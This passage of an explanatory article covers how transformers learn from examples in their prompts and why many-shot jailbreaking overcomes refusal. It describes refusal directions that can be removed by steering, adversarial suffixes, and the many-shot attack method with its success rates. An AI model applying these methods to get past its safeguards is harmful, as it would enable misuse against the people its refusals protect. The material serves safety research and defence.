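# How in-context learning works in transformers, and why long prompts can overcome refusal

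## How a transformer reads a long prompt and learns to refuse

In-context learning is a language model's adaptation to a task or pattern shown in its prompt (the text it receives), without any change to its stored weights. For example, a user can show a model a few worked examples and have it complete the next one in the same way. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that exploits this ability by placing a very large number of examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request. With enough examples, a model that would normally refuse the request answers it. The explanation depends on how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses earlier text and how developers train it to refuse.

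### Tokens, activations and attention

Take the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, heavy:". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector of numbers, often a few thousand long, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that a model holds for one token position at one layer is an activation, and each layer changes it by adding to it:

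new hₜ = old hₜ + attention(h₁, …, hₜ) + MLP

Here hₜ is the activation at position t. Because every layer adds to a running total, researchers call that total the residual stream.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each activation the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices that the model learned in training. It takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at each position up to t, which gives a score for each of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

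Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Without the division by √dₖ, large scores could put nearly all the weight on one position early in training, which makes learning harder. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. At the last colon of the example prompt, one head might put most of its weight on the words that followed the earlier colons.

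The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the result of the attention step at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A capable model gives "light" a high probability here. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

M in the formula is the causal mask. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, described setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. That first transformer also had an encoder, which could use both earlier and later tokens. Chat models generally keep only the masked half, the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". The mask is needed in training because without it a model could read the token it is supposed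 to predict, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

The mask lets a token affect later positions but not earlier ones. The pair "hot: cold" affects the activation at "heavy", but replacing "heavy" with "wet" changes no activation before that word, at any layer. The activations at the examples in a long prompt therefore don't depend on the question that comes after them. The examples affect the answer only because later positions draw on them, and only the positions at the very end can draw on the whole prompt.

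### Learning from the prompt and learning by training

The antonym prompt contains three shots, or worked examples with their answers. Given "heavy:" alone, a model might continue with a definition, a weight in kilograms or a list of metals. The three pairs show that the task is to give the antonym.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, established the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. Zero-shot prompts gave the model only an instruction, one-shot prompts gave it a single example, and few-shot prompts gave it as many examples as would fit in its context window (the longest text it can take in), typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, so the larger models made better use of examples.

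Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer runs the model on training texts, measures how little probability it gave to the right tokens, computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce that error) and adjusts the weights slightly. After many such steps, the model behaves differently for every later prompt. The three antonym pairs, by contrast, affect the model only while they are in the prompt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, makes the same distinction and adds that learning from the prompt takes less computation because it needs no gradients. Researchers are less sure why learning from the prompt works. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning among the proposed interpretations.

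### How training produces refusals

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually by combining several methods, and most of its refusals come from this later stage.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests and pairs each with an example answer. Some of the requests are harmful, and for these the example answer is a polite refusal. Training raises the probability of each token in that refusal.

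In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals get higher scores than harmful answers do.

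Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the developer minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls when the refusal gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the harmful answer does.

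All three methods shift probabilities so that refusal becomes likely after the kinds of request in the training data, while leaving most of what the model knows in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models already refuse a good deal before any chat training, so this training may mostly amplify an existing tendency.

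### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of what refusal looks like inside a model. They studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights). For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The resulting vector, r, is the refusal direction.

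They tested it with activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. One intervention removes the direction from every activation x, at all layers and positions:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If r̂ happened to point along the third coordinate, this would set the third coordinate to zero and leave the rest alone. The other intervention adds the direction at one layer, x′ = x + αr, with α setting the strength. With the direction removed, the models answered harmful requests that they had refused before. With it added, they refused harmless ones. Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour needs it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, so passing both is stronger evidence than a correlation.

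Arditi and colleagues named the vector the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but left open whether it represents refusal or a related concept, such as harm.

### Is one direction enough?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied that open question in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chat software puts marker tokens before and after each user message. Leaving out the markers after the message lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Activations at the user's last word clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last marker clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

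To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions are different, the researchers followed harmless instructions with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

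A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes activations as input, can exploit this. For example, a probe might predict from one activation whether a text is in French. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of this kind, Latent Guard, which flags harmful requests using the model's own harmfulness signal. It did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect such requests. A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

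In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked how many refusal directions there are. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that passed both the removal and addition tests while changing little else. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions, although more of the vectors in a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew. They also found directions that were independent in the strict sense that removing one did not change how strongly the others appeared at any layer. Removing four or more of these directions together made a small Gemma model give harmful answers more often than removing the difference of averages did.

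A search like this might find directions that no real prompt affects. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of the extra directions by training nonsense suffixes to suppress it, and the suffixes overcame the model's refusal 36% of the time. So input text can affect at least one of these directions.

Another way to count dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. If you measure the height, arm span and leg length of a thousand people, the three numbers mostly rise and fall together, so the first component, roughly "overall size", covers most of the variation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applied PCA to refusals and found that covering 80% of the variance required substantially more components for over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, than for refusals of harmful requests.

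Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They extracted one, two, three or five directions with PCA and two other methods, then tried to use them to switch refusal on and off in two small models. One direction worked nearly as well as five for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. But even five were too few when the refusals came from an instruction to decline every request. Removing them did not stop the refusals in Llama 3.1, and it damaged the text that Qwen2.5 produced.

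Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals over crime, missing information and abilities the model lacks. The directions for these kinds differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet steering Gemma 2 with any of them made it refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Some of this similarity arises because there is little room for differences when a model refuses nearly everything, but refusals of both kinds of prompt also rose together as the steering got stronger. Removing directions produced larger differences. On a pool of refused prompts, removing a direction computed from a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14.1% of Gemma 2's refusals, while removing one computed from all eleven kinds reversed 81.1%.

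These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Even if refusal has many parts inside the model, a single vector can be enough to turn safety refusals on or off in the models tested. The steering experiments don't show how a long prompt moves activations when nobody edits them. Later studies examine this as activation drift, the movement of a fixed query's activation as more examples come before it.

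### Longer context windows and many-shot jailbreaking

Unlike steering, which needs access to a model's internals, many-shot jailbreaking needs only a long prompt. According to Anthropic, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and some held 1,000,000 or more by April 2024. The attacker fills this space with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. With a handful of examples, the model still tends to refuse. Anthropic tested up to 256 examples and found that harmful answers became increasingly likely beyond a certain number. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds of them.

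### How researchers count successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a person but is more often software. The simplest kind checks for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Other judges are classifiers trained for the task, or general chat models given the request and the response and asked to judge whether the response gave real help.

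The choice of judge greatly affects how many harmful responses are counted. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three chat models were about as precise, at 81% to 94%, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. If a model answers 50 out of 100 harmful requests, the best of these three would catch about 32 of the answers and the worst about three. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text flipped the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

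Judges also disagree with one another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between their verdicts on individual responses, even between judges of the same style, so it reported its results under several judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that some new attacks score highly more because they exploit the judge's errors than because they get the model to produce harmful responses.

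Model rankings depend less on the choice of judge than attack success rates do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a phrase-matching judge and a chat-model judge. The two judges gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A rise in attack success measured by one judge within one experiment is therefore better evidence than a gap of the same size between two papers that used different judges. Even such a rise can mislead for many-shot attacks, because the examples may change the style of the answers as well as their content, and chat-model judges are sensitive to style.

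## First explanations of in-context learning: copying heads, task vectors and gradient descent

The GPT-3 paper of 2020 named in-context learning but did not explain it, leaving open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from training. For the antonym prompt that ended in "heavy:", recognition might be enough, because training text contains many antonyms. If a rule is invented for the prompt, the model has to learn it from the examples.

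In 2022 and 2023, researchers proposed three explanations of in-context learning. The first is that attention heads find earlier occurrences of a pattern in the text and copy what came next. The second is that the model compresses the examples into a vector that represents the task. The third is that attention does the same arithmetic as a step of training.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one kind of attention head, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and A now appears again, the head makes B more likely.

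Suppose each word is one token, and a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, a few sentences later, "Mrs" again. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At "Dursley", the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Mrs", and copies information about it into the activation at "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer computes a query from "Mrs" and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. The key at "Dursley" matches because it includes the copied information. The induction head then attends to "Dursley" and copies it forward, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

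One layer is not enough for this, because an attention score depends only on the activations at the two positions involved. Before the first attention layer, the activation at "Dursley" contains no information about "Mrs".

To find such heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next prediction (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass by relying on word pairs from the training text.

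Literal copying would not solve the antonym prompt. At the last colon, a head that matched earlier colons would promote the earlier answers, "cold", "short" and "late", which are all wrong here. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that in larger models the same heads also match loosely, finding something similar to A and predicting something similar to B. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also handled harder tasks. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on invented lines of text that each followed one of four templates, with a number after a colon to label the template. About 65% of its attention from the colons went to earlier lines with the same template. These examples show what such heads can do, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

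### The evidence for induction heads

The broadest evidence comes from 34 models that Olsson and colleagues followed through training. They scored in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct token, measured in nats, so a large difference means the model predicts much better with more text to draw on.

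The difference was less than 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never developed much in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions are also what induction heads would cause. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the window. The model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

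Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position j with the key at the position before it:

kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The blend gives a head information about the previous token that would otherwise have to come from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it sooner.

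The most direct test is ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model and measuring the effect. In small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning. They did not run ablations on their larger models, where their evidence is correlations and analogy with the small models. They also noted that larger models might form other circuits in the same window of training, and that these could contribute more than induction heads do.

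Later ablations in small models gave mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight open models it examined, with prefix-matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced a score for in-context copying in three of the models. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, and in one Pythia model removing an MLP did more damage than removing the head. A weak effect from removing one head is hard to interpret because other induction heads in the same model might compensate.

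The loss-based score also probably misses much of what makes large models good at using examples. After the window, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, while few-shot accuracy in the GPT-3 paper rose with model size.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The earlier layers turn the examples S into a vector θ, and the later layers use θ to answer the query x:

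T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

T is the whole model, A is the part that learns from the examples, and f is the part that applies the result. The claim is not trivial because in an ordinary prompt every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

To separate the stages, Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", in place of "Corn", and saved the activation at the last arrow after a middle layer. This activation is the task vector, and it can't contain anything about corn. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved vector at the same layer. If the vector contains the task, the model should now name a colour.

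They tried this on 18 simple tasks, including translation, verb forms and capital cities, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the transplanted vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%.

A vector that works in an empty prompt might still have little effect when the prompt contains examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore also showed the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples were of picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples were of putting a verb in the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples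 but mostly used the vector.

The tasks were simple, with one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues also did not explain how the model computes the vector or how the later layers use it.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found a similar kind of vector and traced it to particular attention heads. Their method begins with normal few-shot prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, and averages the output of every head over them. Next they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might stand next to "short". The examples now say little about the task, and the model does worse. They then replace the output of one head with its average from the normal prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises:

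effect of head a = P(correct | a replaced) − P(correct)

They repeat this for each head and average the effect over many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects out of 448. Those heads mostly attended to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the selected heads

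Todd and colleagues add vₜ to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way up the layers. They tested this on six tasks, using only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
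| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The choice of heads mattered, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% without examples when they instead added the average of the whole activation. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time on its own, and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector added.

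The vector doesn't contain the answers. Its effect falls sharply when it is added at a late layer, which suggests that later layers still have to retrieve the fact that the opposite of "heavy" is "light". On this account, the examples select a task and the model's weights supply the knowledge. The method resembles the one used for the refusal direction. Examples in ordinary text can therefore produce the kind of internal change that steering makes by hand. Neither study of these vectors tested whether examples of harmful compliance change refusal in this way.

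### How much one vector can hold

On a knowledge task in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), vectors built from three or more examples were as effective as the real examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and, once inserted, acts like one representative example. This would explain why a single vector can replace a whole set of examples.

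If that is right, a task that one good example can't convey should be hard to transplant. This account also doesn't fully explain the effect of long prompts, because if the vector is complete after a handful of examples, it isn't obvious why a model should behave differently after 256.

The task information may also need more than one direction, though still only a small part of the activation, much as some studies found for refusal. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, worked with prompts that showed relations between facts, and corrupted some of them so that the examples no longer agreed on one relation. They then copied part of the activation from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. In Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, copying along 68 to 73 directions that they computed restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy,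 while copying everything else restored none. Copying the same part from a prompt about a different relation moved the answers towards that relation.

### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy

Induction heads and function vectors both rely on attention to the examples, so the same heads might be responsible for both. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by how well it did on the random-token test and by how much it contributed to function vectors, then compared the top 2% of each ranking. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated, with a typical function-vector head at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

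This correlation can distort an ablation, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that help build function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads by rank alone, and found that losing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than losing random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads in models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

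The comparison favors function-vector heads, because the researchers select them by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts and then test them on few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by selecting the heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others. The large difference on the new tasks makes it unlikely that the selection explains the result.

Yin and Steinhardt also ran the ablations with the loss-based score of Olsson and colleagues, which measures how much better a model predicts the later parts of a text than the earlier ones. On this score, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models of 345 million parameters or more, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both this score and accuracy on a task given ten examples,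 for which function-vector heads matter more.

Induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be related, judging by how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that models first learn simple copying and later build something more abstract from it. They also considered that these heads might do both jobs at once, but this fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so copying may account for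 some of the few-shot ability early in training.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Neither kind of head explains how a model could fit a rule to numbers it has never seen. Suppose a prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6.

Gradient descent could learn this rule with a model that has one weight, w, and predicts wx. The error to reduce is half the sum of the squared mistakes:

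L(w) = ½ [(w×1 − 2)² + (w×2 − 4)²]

The weight w starts at 0, where the gradient is (0 − 2)×1 + (0 − 4)×2 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0 − 0.1×(−10) = 1.0. The prediction at 3 is then 1.0 × 3 = 3.0, halfway from the starting prediction of 0 to the right answer.

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, gives the same number. Let each example's input be its key and its output be its value, and let 3 be the query. The products of the query with the two keys are 3 and 6. Weight the values by these products, add them up and scale by 0.1:

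0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0

The match isn't a coincidence of these numbers. For any examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a query x and a step size η, one gradient step from zero gives

(η Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The left side is gradient descent, which combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the query. The right side is linear attention, which compares the query with each example without forming that weight. The weight that gradient descent would update belongs to a small imaginary model, not to the transformer.

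A second layer can take a second step if it uses the remaining errors. After the first step, the model predicts 1 and 2 for the two examples, leaving errors of 1 and 2. Attention over these errors adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, and the prediction rises from 3.0 to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues set out this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They also trained small attention-only models on regression problems and found that the models' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues found that even on simple problems like these, transformers can learn to imitate several methods. Depending on the depth of the model and the noise in the data, the transformers' predictions matched gradient descent, ridge regression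 or exact least squares.

Dai and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023). They compared GPT models that had examples in the prompt with copies fine-tuned on the same examples. On several classification tasks, prompting and fine-tuning changed the models' attention outputs in similar ways.

### Do pretrained models behave like gradient descent?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) disputed this account in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Part of their objection is that the regression studies trained transformers specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, whereas a language model acquires the ability as a by-product of predicting text. The weights in the theoretical constructions also have properties that those of real language models lack.

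Shen and colleagues then tested real models, and one test changed the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once is a sum, so order makes no difference. With (2, 4) before (1, 2), the prediction above is still 3.0. A decoder-only transformer has a causal mask, so changing the order can change its answer. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order.

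Another test compared LLaMA-7B given examples in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those examples. How closely the two agreed on three measures of performance varied with the dataset and the number of examples, and the two methods changed the probabilities of possible outputs in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis.

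A defender of the account could reply that these tests compare in-context learning with the wrong kind of gradient descent. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the language model itself. In the construction, attention instead updates a small model that exists only in the activations, and its steps could look quite unlike fine-tuning. This reply somewhat weakens the evidence from the LLaMA comparison, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody knows in advance what the small model would be in, say, a translation task. In a related point, Hendel and colleagues noted that the regression studies assume a known set of parameters for gradient descent to update.

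Softmax causes a further difficulty because it makes the output a weighted average of the values. In the example above, it would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, for an output of about 3.9. An average of the values 2 and 4 can't reach 6 unless other parts of the model change it. Real language models mostly use softmax, so the exact identity with a gradient step doesn't carry over to them.

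Deutch, Magar and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that even untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on the measures of similarity to gradient descent. This weakens the kind of evidence that Dai and colleagues had offered. They also noticed that in ordinary fine-tuning, unlike in-context learning, later layers influence the updates to earlier ones. A version of gradient descent without that influence resembled in-context learning more closely.

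In 2026, Tang and colleagues still described gradient descent as something in-context learning can implement in controlled settings. A separate identity from 2025 rewrites a prompt's effect as a rank-one change to the weights, and it does not require the model to follow a training algorithm.

### One architecture, several mechanisms

Whether a transformer uses copying heads or task vectors may depend on its training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of these probabilities. Given a sequence from one chain, the transformer had to predict the next state.

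The network can do this well in two ways. It can count how often each state has followed each other state in the sequence so far. If state 3 has appeared five times and state 7 followed four times, the network can give state 7 a probability of about 80% the next time it reaches state 3. This works for any chain, including new ones. Or the network can work out which of its training chains produced the sequence and use the table stored in its weights. This needs a shorter sequence but fails on new chains. Early or simpler versions of both methods used only how often each state occurred, not which state followed which, so Gibson and colleagues distinguished four phases in all.

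They traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed. Networks that counted transitions used a statistical version of the induction head. It attends to every state that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and averages them. Networks that identified the chain used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues named a task recognition head. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

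φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The final MLP combines φₙ with the current state to predict the next state. The average φₙ is a task vector. When the researchers took this vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted according to chain B's table, as in the experiments with language models.

Which circuit a network ended up with depended mostly on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, it went straight to memorising them. With more, it formed an induction head first and could predict new chains. If there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains, enough further training would replace the induction head with task recognition, and the network would lose the ability to predict new chains. Above that number, there were too many tables to store, and the induction head stayed. The estimate of 7,000 is extrapolated from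 how long the switch took in smaller cases.

Gibson and colleagues also tested why the lower limit falls where it does. They propose that the circuits race to learn, and that whichever first makes useful predictions receives more of the training signal. Two results fit this explanation. The limit roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction circuit alone, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain its input came from.

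Task vectors can also represent tasks the network hasn't memorised. In a simplified network without an induction head, a large enough task vector could carry the counts themselves, and the network then handled new chains if it had trained on enough different ones. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised a known task or learned a new one, which is the question the GPT-3 paper left open.

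These networks are far smaller than any chat model, and Gibson and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found the circuit that builds task vectors in a large language model. Their analysis does suggest that when a network relies on memorised chains, its task vectors encode how probable each chain is, given the sequence so far. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning use these probabilities to predict how behaviour changes as examples accumulate.

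## The 2024 discovery that many examples overcome refusal

Studies from 2023 had described few-shot attacks, in which a few examples of harmful compliance could weaken a model's refusals, but most context windows at the time had little room for more examples. Anthropic, working with researchers at several universities, tested the effect of increasing the number of examples into the hundreds. The company published the results in April 2024, after confidentially briefing other AI developers, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year.

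### What the researchers tested

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, the company's own chat model. Some also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. The harmful examples came from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to avoid harm. The researchers sent each attack as a single long prompt through a programming interface, because ordinary chat apps did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

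Anthropic tested three kinds of behaviour. For malicious use, the helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 questions on violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. For personality, they used yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with example answers that displayed the trait. For insults, they paired abusive answers with 568 harmless questions on subjects such as cooking or buying a guitar.

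Claude 2.0 judged success on the malicious questions by sorting responses into refusals and potentially harmful answers, after being shown about a dozen labelled cases. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 2,000 test responses. A success therefore means that the tested model complied, even if its answer was inaccurate or useless.

### How often the attack succeeded

Claude 2.0 refused nearly every malicious request when the prompt contained eight or fewer examples. The table shows the attack success rate as the number of examples (shots) increased.

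| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anthropic saw no plateau in the success rate. The paper gives no error bars, but every percentage matches a whole number out of 256, so each was probably measured on 256 requests. With that sample size, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The overall rise is far larger than this, but the small increase for discrimination between 128 and 205 shots isn't, so the evidence against a plateau is weaker for that category than for the others.

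The other behaviours took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. The comparison between companies uses only the personality questions, and a one-word answer to one of these provides no dangerous help. The attack's near-total success on them is better evidence that the models follow patterns than that all five would have assisted with serious crimes.

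A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. GPT-4 judged the responses. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack HarmBench's creators had tried on the model. Combining the examples with other known jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%. Anthropic called this an unofficial replication attempt. A replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

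All of these rates are out of date, because they describe models from 2023 and Anthropic had already added protections to its systems by the time it published.

### Examples on a different topic from the request

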